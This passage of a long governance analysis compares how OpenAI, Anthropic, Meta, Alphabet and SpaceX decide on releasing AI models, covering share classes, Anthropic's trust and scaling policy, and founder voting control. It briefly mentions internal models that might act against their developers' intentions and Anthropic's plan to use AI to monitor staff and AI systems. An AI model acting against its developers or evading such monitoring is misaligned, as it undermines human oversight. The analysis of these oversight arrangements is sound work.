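The test in India is stronger evidence against relying on a veto, because OpenAI and Microsoft already had a joint body that was supposed to clear models before release. Microsoft had the model and did not wait for clearance. To prevent that, OpenAI's board would have needed a way to withhold models from the company's largest investor, and using it could have started a conflict as serious as the one over Altman. By Murati's account, GPT-4 Turbo was reviewed only because she compared what two colleagues had told her, which a veto held by outside directors would not have prompted her to do.

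A veto would also not have resolved the complaints unrelated to releases. Altman was accused of failing to disclose his ownership of OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and of misleading one director about whether McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board. Directors who believed this would have had to judge every release on reports from someone they did not trust. Eventually they would have had to dismiss him anyway or accept that their veto depended on his reports.

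A right to approve releases would have helped the board more, because a chief executive who launched a product without asking would plainly have broken a rule. If OpenAI had had such a rule in 2022, the directors could have told employees exactly what Altman had done wrong. But they would have been accusing him of launching ChatGPT, the company's most successful product, and the employees were about to sell shares that owed much of their value to it. The directors would have had a better chance of enforcing the rule over an earlier, less important product, when the company had less to lose from a delay.

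## Anthropic's trust, board and founder share

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but had to reverse the decision because the employees and the largest investor supported him. Anthropic divides the power to choose and remove its leaders among more people. An independent trust elects most of the directors, the seven co-founders control most other shareholder votes, and the employees have their own class of shares.

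Anthropic described this structure in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 and first sold shares to the public the next month. It priced them at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

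### Five classes of shares

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
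| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The general vote covers most shareholder questions, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Suppose an investor proposes that Anthropic release no model until outside testers have cleared it, and that the founders' company has 501 of 1,000 votes and the Class A shareholders have the other 499. If the founders' company votes no, the proposal fails even if every Class A shareholder supports it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that selling more Class A shares would not weaken the founders' majority. It would only divide the 499 votes among more people.

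Investors who bought in the offering have very few of those votes. They paid $81.3 billion for about 980 million shares, at $83 each. The $1.5 trillion valuation implies roughly 18 billion shares in total, so these investors own between 5% and 6% of the company. They would have about 27 of the 1,000 votes if every share were Class A, but they have somewhat more because Class N shares don't vote.

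The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. A founder who did so would keep shares worth about $4 billion at the offering price, and the seven would keep the same control over the general vote through Class F. The donations would reduce both what they could gain from a hasty launch and what they could lose if it went wrong.

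If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share in a general vote, its 501 votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. A 60 to 40 split among Class A shareholders would therefore split the founders' votes 60 to 40, and the Class A majority would win. When all seven founders vote on a yes-or-no question, one side always has at least four of them, so a deadlock requires a founder to abstain or leave.

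Public investors have a few rights outside the general vote. Delaware law usually lets a class vote separately on a charter amendment that would damage its particular rights. Because Anthropic is now a listed company, shareholders with $2 million of stock, about 24,000 shares at the offering price, can sue over how the directors balance profit against the public purpose. But public investors cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes, and ordinary shareholder votes do not decide whether a model is released.

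### The trust's majority on the board

The trust's four directors are a majority of the seven-member board. If they agreed, they could dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or pass a resolution reserving release decisions for the board. The trustees cannot simply order them to do either, because directors owe their duties to the company, whoever elected them.

This majority is less secure than it looks. Sharma notes that the charter sets additional approval requirements for one of the trust's four seats. The trustees can therefore freely choose only three directors, one short of a majority.

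According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the trust had three directors on the board in early October: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official under Donald Trump; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. A fourth, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him. The board's other three directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the board's chair; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors with preferred shares had elected.

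Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a release and the other three had voted against the delay, Amodei would have decided. The trust can therefore lose control of the board when one of its seats is empty, and the trustees had left this one empty for about five months. The listing also ended the investors' power to elect their own director, because the founders' Class F share now controls the election for all three seats that the trust does not fill.

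Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need an independent committee for nominations and corporate governance. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trustees still elect their own directors, but one of the company's most senior managers helps run the committee that would normally check management.

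### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Two of Anthropic's managers decide whether to release a model. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the procedure in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and was still listed by Anthropic as current on 2 December. The procedure centres on a Risk Report, which covers every model that Anthropic has released. The report also covers any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either because it might act against its developers' intentions or because it might automate research.

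Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks outside experts for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then review the draft and the comments and make the final decision. They don't have to send the report to the board and the trustees until they have approved it. They must then include their decision and the employees' comments.

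The directors and trustees therefore learn of the decision after it has been made. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and can release a model between reports. If that model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, the company must publish an analysis of it, but the policy doesn't require the directors or trustees to see that analysis before the launch. They have to rely on the regular briefings due to the trustees under the policy and on whatever managers choose to tell the board.

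Anthropic's prospectus describes a separate check for individual releases. According to Sharma's summary, a group called the Frontier Red Team studies before each release whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic may then delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. The company decides case by case, so a bad result does not automatically stop the launch.

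The Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose advice the chief executive can reject. The officer's duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions", which looks like a right of approval. But the policy doesn't say what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, or who appoints and dismisses the officer. Nothing in it would stop the chief executive or the directors from replacing an officer who refused to approve a launch with someone more willing to do so.

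Employees could make such a dispute harder to hide. Anthropic must share the full report with at least 200 of them and a minimally redacted version with nearly all the rest. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least one director must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a quarterly summary of all complaints about suspected breaches. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sensible.

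### The board's power over the policy

The board has more say over Anthropic's standards than over its releases. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board decides whether to approve them after consulting the trustees. OpenAI's arrangement is roughly the opposite. A board committee can halt a release, but the chief executive approves changes to the safety framework.

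Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, shows how much such a change can matter. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused and the others didn't, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

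That argument has some merit, but a company in a race can use it to excuse almost anything. Anthropic has retained two commitments to delay. If it has a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Both conditions require Anthropic to know a lot about its competitors' unreleased models, and it concedes that it will often lack this information.

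### When the trustees must approve

The trustees' right of approval depends on how managers justify going ahead. Suppose Anthropic's staff find that a model could help a small team make a chemical weapon. If managers conclude that the safeguards will stop such a team, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the Risk Report on their own. Managers might instead conclude that the safeguards could fail, but that the team could get the same help from a competitor's model. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis, and when it "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

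Either body can then block the report by withholding its approval. Anthropic must also explain what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, what benefits it expects from going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and push for regulation. A second approver is sensible here because a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to argue that somebody else would have done the harm anyway, and people with no money at stake are better placed to doubt that argument.

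The weak point is that someone has to decide when the argument plays a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so an executive whose decision the trustees might review also decides, in effect, whether they review it. Managers could describe a comparison with competitors as one consideration among many and approve the report themselves. The trustees could object when they received the report, but the model might already be on sale. The approval also applies to the report, not to a particular launch.

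Since April 2026 the trustees have been able to require an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They see a nearly complete version of the report and can publish their criticisms, apart from confidential details. But they normally receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and then have 30 days to comment, so the review may not be finished before a launch. Anthropic says it may later require reviewers to finish before the board and the trustees consider the report.

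### The safety and risk committee

The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL. The trust elected both, so neither owes his seat to the founders. Narasimhan runs a company that cannot sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, which is useful experience for someone who may have to tell an AI company to delay a release. Neither man has the technical background of Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, the AI researchers on OpenAI's safety committee.

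No published document appears to give the committee a veto. The Responsible Scaling Policy mentions only the full board, not the committee. Unless the board has privately passed a resolution giving the two directors the power to hold back a model, they can only question managers and advise the other directors.

This makes it weaker on paper than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which has formally requested two delays. It may have more influence than its powers alone give it, because its members hold two of the trust's four seats and could ask the other two directors to join them in ordering a delay. But if a trust seat is empty or one of the four disagrees, the others need the vote of a director whom the founders can replace.

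### Who can change or enforce the trust

The trust has no expiry date. Its trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so they do not depend on the chief executive for reappointment, unlike members of OpenAI's advisory group. Before the listing, according to loops, the charter allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. He found no way in the charter for other shareholders to overrule the trust, but presumed that the trust agreement, which was then secret, contained one. Anthropic has since filed the agreement with its prospectus.

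In Mowshowitz's reading, founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and the employees' role comes from their Class E shares, which carry votes on specified protections. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a plan for those shares to act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei for launching a model against their wishes, the founders could not reverse the decision with the Class F share alone, because it has no vote on the trust's seats. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, which elected those directors. OpenAI's staff got Altman back by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat and would also have this legal route, so the trustees would have to persuade them as well as the directors.

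The same rule protects the trust from the founders. If the founders wanted to weaken the trust because it was obstructing a profitable launch, they would have to convince employees, some of whom would have read the unredacted Risk Report. The strength of this protection depends on what the employees want. Many joined because they worry about AI, but those who own shares also gain when a model sells.

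Outside shareholders can do very little to defend the trust. To enforce the trust agreement in court, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a continuous year, and must stay above 10% until the case ends. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share. At the offering price, 10% of all Anthropic's shares would cost $150 billion. The required stake would cost less because Class N shares don't vote, but the sum would still be very large. Investors who buy shares in the offering can't use them to meet the one-year requirement before November 2027.

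The company, the voting trustees and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement, and they do not need 10%. That is useful if an outsider attacks the trust, but less so if the trustees neglect their work, because the people entitled to sue would then be the trustees themselves and the managers and founders whom the trustees are supposed to watch. A group of pension funds with $10 billion of shares could sue over how the company balances profit and public benefit, but not over a breach of the trust agreement.

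Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. If the share passed to someone with no commitment to the company's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to KSL. Those provisions leave directors wide discretion, so a new holder who could choose four directors would probably get most of what he wanted.

### When the founders leave

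The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so five must leave before the founders lose control. As founders leave, power becomes concentrated in fewer people. Four must agree on how to use the 50.1% when all seven remain, but if only three remained, two could decide, and those two might be Dario and Daniela Amodei.

After the share disappears, Class A shareholders control the general vote and can elect the other three directors. They cannot replace the whole board at once, because the directors will then serve three-year terms in three groups, with one group up for election each year. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can remove directors on such a board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. An investor who thought Anthropic was releasing models too slowly would have to win elections over several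 years, and would still face the trust's four directors.

The trust would gain most from the founders' departure, because the founders could no longer join with the employees to overrule the trustees. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until enough of them have gone, and the trust to run it after that. The quality of the trustees will therefore matter more in ten or twenty years than it does today.

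### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up the development of better AI, which could bring on other dangers before anyone is ready for them. Anthropic crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation.

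Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year better methods make training three times as effective and developers use three times as much computing power. Their training is then effectively nine times as large after one year and 81 times as large after two. A developer moving at double the pace would make that 81-fold gain in one year. The trend must also look likely to accelerate further if it continues. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, and said it had proved difficult to put into practice.

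Anthropic made the announcement in its prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the document. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might notice a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, eight days before it set the share price, it wrote that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

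A day earlier, Anthropic had said in a technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have crossed the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is a forecast. Acting on a forecast makes sense because, by the time test scores show that research has sped up, the faster research has already happened. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that Anthropic crossed the threshold by July.

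Anthropic wrote only that "we" had made the determination. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who have the final say on risk assessments, most likely made it. American securities law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign its registration statement, in person or through someone they authorise, so the directors at least put their names to the announcement, though that does not show that they debated it. The trustees do not have to sign, and it is unclear whether anyone consulted them.

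The announcement did not change who can approve a release. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include research into much stronger security and tests of its own safeguards that find more weaknesses than outside bounty hunters do. It also plans to keep a central record of all critical work on its models and use AI to search that record for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. It promises at least one disinterested external review of its progress. None of these plans requires a pause or gives the board or the trust a new right of approval.

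It is unclear whether Anthropic's commitments to delay could apply yet. They depend on a particular model crossing the threshold, and Anthropic has announced only that its expected progress crosses it. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry, at this stage, have controls that would stop even a chief executive from getting around the rules on how staff may use a model. Those controls would directly limit the person who approves releases, but Anthropic will not promise to follow these industry-wide recommendations alone.

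The timing angered some campaigners. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* story, reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of racing towards AI that can build itself. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI. A trust meant to look after humanity's long-term interests would be an obvious body to rebut or endorse that accusation.

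### Trustees without an AI safety background

Mowshowitz complains that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its membership largely supports his view. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Christopher Stubbs, who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, joined in October. Anthropic's prospectus describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of these four became known for work in AI safety.

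Anthropic's defence is that the trust has a different job. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company expects the trustees to deal mainly with long-range issues and extreme events. For instance, they can make sure that leaders have reason to test future models carefully instead of putting first place in the market above everything else. Popular AI notes that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. Their job requires judging character and institutions. Bernanke managed a central bank through the 2008 financial crisis, and few AI researchers have similar experience.

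The trustees make a similar case. When he joined, Bernanke said in a statement published by Anthropic (2026) that the outcome of AI would depend partly on "the institutions we build around it". Stubbs said he uses AI in his research every day and, as a teacher, has confronted some of the hard questions it raises. He also advises the US government on defence technology and has led large scientific projects, so he can probably question a technical argument better than the critics' description of the trust suggests.

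This defence works well for choosing directors, but less well for the decisions Anthropic has since given the trustees, such as whether competitors' models really make its own less dangerous, or whether a redaction hides something important. The trustees can order an external review, and probably should whenever their approval is needed. If the reviewers and Anthropic's staff disagreed, the trustees would still have to decide whom to believe, which would be easier for a trustee who had built or tested such models.

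Keeping the trustees independent may be harder than finding trustees with expertise. They are barred from owning shares in Anthropic, but one of them, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. If trustees can hope for a senior job at the company, they still have a financial reason to please its managers, though Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he was lenient as a trustee. Anthropic could make trustees wait several years before joining the company, as some governments do with regulators who want to work in the industry they oversaw.

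Anthropic also calls the trust a check on how it "develops and deploys AI". That is fair over a period of years, but little public evidence shows how the trustees have used their influence so far, including over the Mythos-class delay. Anthropic's (2026) annual public benefit report closes with a commentary from the trust, which the trustees could use to list the decisions they had questioned and how managers responded.

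Anthropic could make the trust more useful before a launch by giving it advance notice of the release of any model significantly more capable than its predecessors. This would be a modest change because, according to loops, the charter in force before the listing already required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees still could not veto the launch, but they would have time to order a review or ask their four directors to call a board meeting.

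## Founder voting control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

The founders of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX own shares with ten votes each, which let them elect every director. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, are also chief executives, so they can push for a launch and choose the directors who might object to it. None of the three companies has a trust like Anthropic's, which elects four of that company's seven directors even though its founders control most shareholder votes.

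### The 9.1% threshold

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *x* of a company, in shares that carry *k* votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. For every *kx* votes the founder has, the others have 1 − *x*. He has a majority if *kx* > 1 − *x*, which rearranges to:

*x* > 1 / (*k* + 1)

If every share carries one vote, a founder needs more than half the company's shares to control shareholder votes. If his shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, he needs more than 1/11 of the shares, or about 9.1%. With twenty votes each, he needs about 4.8%. A founder with ten-vote shares could sell 90% of his company and still win every shareholder vote decided by a simple majority. He would then bear only a tenth of the shareholders' losses from a bad release, although he had chosen the directors who allowed it.

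The founder needs a larger stake to outvote the other shareholders if some of them also own ten-vote shares, and a smaller one if the company has issued non-voting shares. If non-voting shares make up a fraction *n* of all shares, the threshold falls to (1 − *n*)/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of votes per founder share. Alphabet's non-voting shares are 45% of its stock, so a founder who held all its ten-vote shares would need only about 5% of the company.

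### Who has the votes

*Meta AGM Results*, an analysis of Meta's May 2026 annual meeting, credits Zuckerberg with about 3.42 billion votes. Attendance figures from Meta (2026) imply a total of about 5.62 billion votes. He therefore holds about 61% of the votes with 13% to 14% of the shares.

At that meeting, a proposal to give every share one vote received 26.5% support. If Zuckerberg voted against it, more than three-quarters of the other votes were in favour. John Elkann, one of the directors who choose Meta's board nominees, was re-elected with 82.7%. But if Zuckerberg voted for him, about half of the other votes, or slightly more, were against Elkann.

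At Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin has 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Their shares with ten votes each make up about 6% of the company's stock. Both are directors, but neither runs the company. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has less than 1% of the votes, and the board has an independent chair.

Pichai does not elect Alphabet's directors, so they could block a model release he wanted without challenging someone who controls their seats. Blocking it would be much harder if Page and Brin both wanted it. If the two founders disagreed, the other shareholders, with 47% of the votes, would decide who sat on the board.

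Musk has about 82% of the votes at SpaceX, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before the company listed in June. The filing's figures imply that he owns roughly 46% of the shares, so he would have close to a majority even if every share carried one vote.

He also has protections that don't depend on the 9.1% threshold. Holders of the ten-vote Class B shares elect 51% of the directors in a separate vote, rounded up, which is currently five of eight. CII (2026), a council of institutional investors, objected that this right lasts as long as a single Class B share remains. If Class B shrank to 2% of the company, someone who owned just over 1% of the company could choose most of the board.

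SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk. Only a majority of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he owns 91.6% of them. Pension fund overseers pointed out in a letter described by Fortune (2026) that "as a mathematical matter" he can lose his job only by voting against himself. OpenAI's board, by contrast, had the power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, though it could not make the decision last.

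### Board committees and AI

None of the three companies has a board committee devoted to AI safety. Meta's audit and privacy committee covers generative AI as part of its work on whether products comply with the law. A separate risk and strategy committee, which met twice in 2025, advises on balancing growth against risk. The full board oversees AI strategy, including the development of frontier models, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026).

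In October 2025 Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee that deals with AI "as needed". It met once that year, and its members are the same three directors who make up the audit committee. In 2026 a Canadian church's pension plan and other investors asked Alphabet to give the audit committee formal responsibility for AI and its risks to human rights. They complained that the company had just removed civil and human rights from its committees' written duties.

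The board opposed the proposal, arguing that all the directors discuss AI regularly and that broadly defined committees can adapt as risks change. The proposal failed. Full-board discussion has the advantage that ten directors hear the evidence instead of three. But if no committee has to examine a model before launch, each director can assume that someone else has asked for the test results.

SpaceX planned only two committees when it listed, one for audit and one for pay and nominations. Its board can create more.

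| Company | Founders' votes | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Committee that covers AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, about 61% | The directors, whom Zuckerberg can replace | Audit and privacy, as part of product compliance |
| Alphabet | Page, 27.4%; Brin, 25.3% | The directors, whom Page and Brin can replace together | Risk and compliance, "as needed" |
| SpaceX | Musk, about 82% | Class B shareholders, chiefly Musk | None |

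None of the companies lists the power to stop a model's release among these committees' duties. Their safety frameworks, at least in the 2025 editions, left the release decision to managers or did not specify who made it.

### A veto the founder can repeal

Meta's board could give three independent directors the power to veto releases. If they vetoed a model that Zuckerberg wanted to launch, he could replace them, and the new directors could repeal that power. Delaware law lets majority shareholders act in writing without a meeting unless the company's charter forbids it, so this might take only days.

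Directors would know that the founder could vote them out. Those who wanted to keep their seats would have reason to use the veto only when they expected the founder to give way. If a founder had never overruled his safety committee, the reason might therefore be that the committee had never seriously opposed him.

The veto would still have some value. To override it, a founder would have to dismiss directors he had supported, probably in public, while staff and customers wondered what the directors had found. The directors' minutes could also help shareholders who later sued. But none of this would stop a founder willing to accept the embarrassment.

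A company's charter could prevent this by requiring a majority of the votes not held by the founder to repeal the veto or remove the directors who hold it. At Meta, Zuckerberg would have to agree to this provision because he can block any charter amendment, but he could not reverse it alone afterward. SpaceX's charter also requires a separate vote, but uses it to protect Musk's position.

Contracts can also bind a company regardless of who controls its board. A large customer could require that an outside tester clear each model before the company supplies it. A loan agreement could let the lender demand early repayment if the company released a model without its safety committee's approval. Such a demand would be a serious threat to a company that had borrowed tens of billions of dollars for data centres. But the customer and the lender would be protecting their own interests. The customer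 might waive its condition in return for a lower price, and the lender might do so for a higher interest rate.

Directors can resign and say why. American securities rules generally require a listed company to disclose within four business days that a director has resigned over a disagreement, and to publish any letter she wrote about it. Regulators and customers would find it hard to ignore a resignation letter that described an unsafe model. But a director can resign only once, and the founder would probably replace her with someone more agreeable.

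Regulators have more lasting powers. In 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Musk of making false statements about taking Tesla private. He settled without admitting or denying the claims, agreeing to pay $20 million, give up Tesla's chairmanship for three years and have some of his public statements approved in advance.

### Meta's privacy committee

A regulator has also changed how Meta's board works. In March 2018 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, announced that it was investigating Facebook, as Meta was then called. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The FTC claimed that Facebook had broken a 2012 privacy order. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new 20-year order.

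The FTC said its new order would end Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions. Facebook had to create a privacy committee of independent directors, appointed through an independent nominating committee. The FTC said that only a supermajority of the board could dismiss them, so an ordinary majority loyal to Zuckerberg could not.

The order also protected Facebook's privacy compliance officers. The committee had to approve them, and only the committee could remove them. That is stronger protection than Anthropic's published policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer or OpenAI gives the members of its Safety Advisory Group. Facebook had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before introducing it, and an outside assessor would check the privacy programme. Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, and faced penalties for a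 false certification.

These rules restrain a founder without taking away his shares, but Meta's directors stand for election every year, and Zuckerberg's votes decide the result. A committee member who lost his support would probably not stay on the board for long, even if he could not have her dismissed during the year. But he would have to vote against the nominating committee's candidate, which would be hard to do quietly.

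The committee's work soon went well beyond privacy. Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* made it responsible for young users' well-being, content and the development of AI. In June 2025 Meta disbanded the committee and moved its duties to the new audit and privacy committee, which met five times in the second half of that year. As of the 2026 annual meeting, its three members were responsible for Meta's accounts, tax policies, cybersecurity, privacy and generative AI, among other things.

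Meta kept the main protections from the FTC order when it merged the committees. Members must still meet the order's independence standards, and only the nominating committee can recommend their appointment or removal. Peggy Alford, who chairs the nominating committee, joined the audit and privacy committee in May 2026, so she leads the group that recommended her. The two committees would check each other better if they shared no members.

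In May 2023 the FTC said that Meta had failed to comply fully with the order, and that the outside assessor had found gaps in the privacy programme. Meta disputed the accusations. The order has clearly been harder to discard than a policy the company wrote for itself, but there is much less evidence that it improved Meta's privacy decisions.

A similar order for AI could protect the members of a safety committee and the company's head of safety, and require a review before each release. It would also need to give the committee a veto, which Meta does not list among the privacy committee's powers. The FTC obtained its order only after Facebook had allegedly broken an earlier one, and waiting for a violation is a poor way to protect people from a dangerous model, especially one whose weights the company has already published.

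### The shareholder suit

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) describes a separate case brought by Facebook's shareholders. One shareholder sued on the company's behalf in April 2018, and others, including California's pension fund for teachers, joined later. They alleged that directors and officers had failed to make Facebook obey the 2012 order, and that the board had approved the $5 billion payment, which they said was too high, to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. They also accused him of trading shares on inside information. The defendants denied all the allegations.

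The shareholders first had to go to trial to inspect the company's records, and eventually received almost 34,000 pages. In May 2023 the court let the main claims proceed. Lawyers questioned 26 witnesses, including Zuckerberg, and four attempts at mediation failed. The trial opened on 16 July 2025, and the parties agreed to settle the next morning, before the court ruled.

The defendants' side agreed to pay $190 million, and Meta would receive what remained after legal fees and taxes. The payment is less than 4% of what Facebook had paid the FTC, and about as much as Meta took in as revenue every eight hours in 2025. The company also agreed to give a board committee quarterly summaries of privacy problems and to strengthen its protections for whistleblowers.

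In another reform, Meta agreed to end Zuckerberg's authority to decide whether directors had conflicts of interest. The earlier policy had let him judge the independence of the directors who were meant to supervise him.

The case shows that a founder's votes do not protect him from being sued. But the shareholders had an unusual advantage because the directors had allegedly ignored a specific legal duty under the 2012 order, and a suit over an AI release might have no comparable basis. Even this comparatively strong case took more than seven years to settle, so the threat of litigation can make directors more careful but cannot stop a particular launch.

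SpaceX's shareholders have fewer options, since Texas lets listed companies block such suits by small shareholders. Wang (2026), reporting on an early version of SpaceX's filing, also found terms that force shareholder disputes into arbitration and limit where investors can bring claims. Arbitration is usually private, so even if investors won a case over a careless release, the public might learn little about what the directors had known.

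### Founder control as companies age

Research on dual-class companies is mostly about whether they make money for shareholders. In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick compiled a list of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002, about 6% of all listed companies. In an ordinary company, an insider with more shares also has more votes, which makes it hard to tell which of the two affects the company's value, but dual-class shares separate them.

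One study compared each company's market value with the value of its assets. Relative to their assets, companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the equity and less when insiders had more of the votes. A founder with 10% of the shares and 53% of the votes therefore has a combination associated with lower company value.

Founders who insist on control may run different kinds of companies to begin with, and those differences could explain the lower values. The researchers tried to account for this by using facts that predicted dual-class shares but probably did not affect value directly, such as whether a company was named after a person. The estimates were similar but less statistically certain, so the study is reasonable evidence, but not proof, that excess voting power lowers a company's value.

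*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) matched dual-class companies with similar single-class ones and followed both from when they went public. Investors initially valued the dual-class companies more highly, but on average that premium disappeared six to nine years after the listing.

According to Lichtenberg, the finance professor Jay Ritter studied technology companies that have listed since 1980. In the three years after listing, those with dual-class shares did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks, and those with a single class did 2.4 points worse. The matched companies still had a premium well beyond three years, so Ritter's result does not contradict the evidence that founder control becomes more costly later.

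Bebchuk and Kastiel argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that founder control should expire, because a founder's skills may matter less as the company and its market change, and his stake may shrink as he sells shares. They suggest a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, which the other shareholders could vote to extend.

They do not expect founders to give up control voluntarily, even when that control plainly lowers the company's value. If a company worth $100 billion would be worth $110 billion without founder control, a founder with 10% of the shares would gain $1 billion by giving up his extra votes. But if control is worth $2 billion to him, he will keep it, and the other shareholders will miss out on $9 billion.

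Google listed in 2004 and Facebook in 2012, so both are well past the age at which the average premium disappeared. They are among the most successful companies in history, and an average is weak evidence about either. SpaceX has only just listed. The proposal at Meta, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, recommended removing the founder's extra votes within about seven years. At Anthropic, control ends when enough founders leave rather than on a set date.

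### A founder who wants to wait

Defenders of founder control say it lets a company make costly choices that take many years to pay off. In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, Tian (2026) cites Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders, who used similar voting power to fund bets that took a decade to succeed. Tian also points to many companies where supervoting shares entrenched failure. The boards of Alphabet and Meta defend their share structures as good for long-term decisions.

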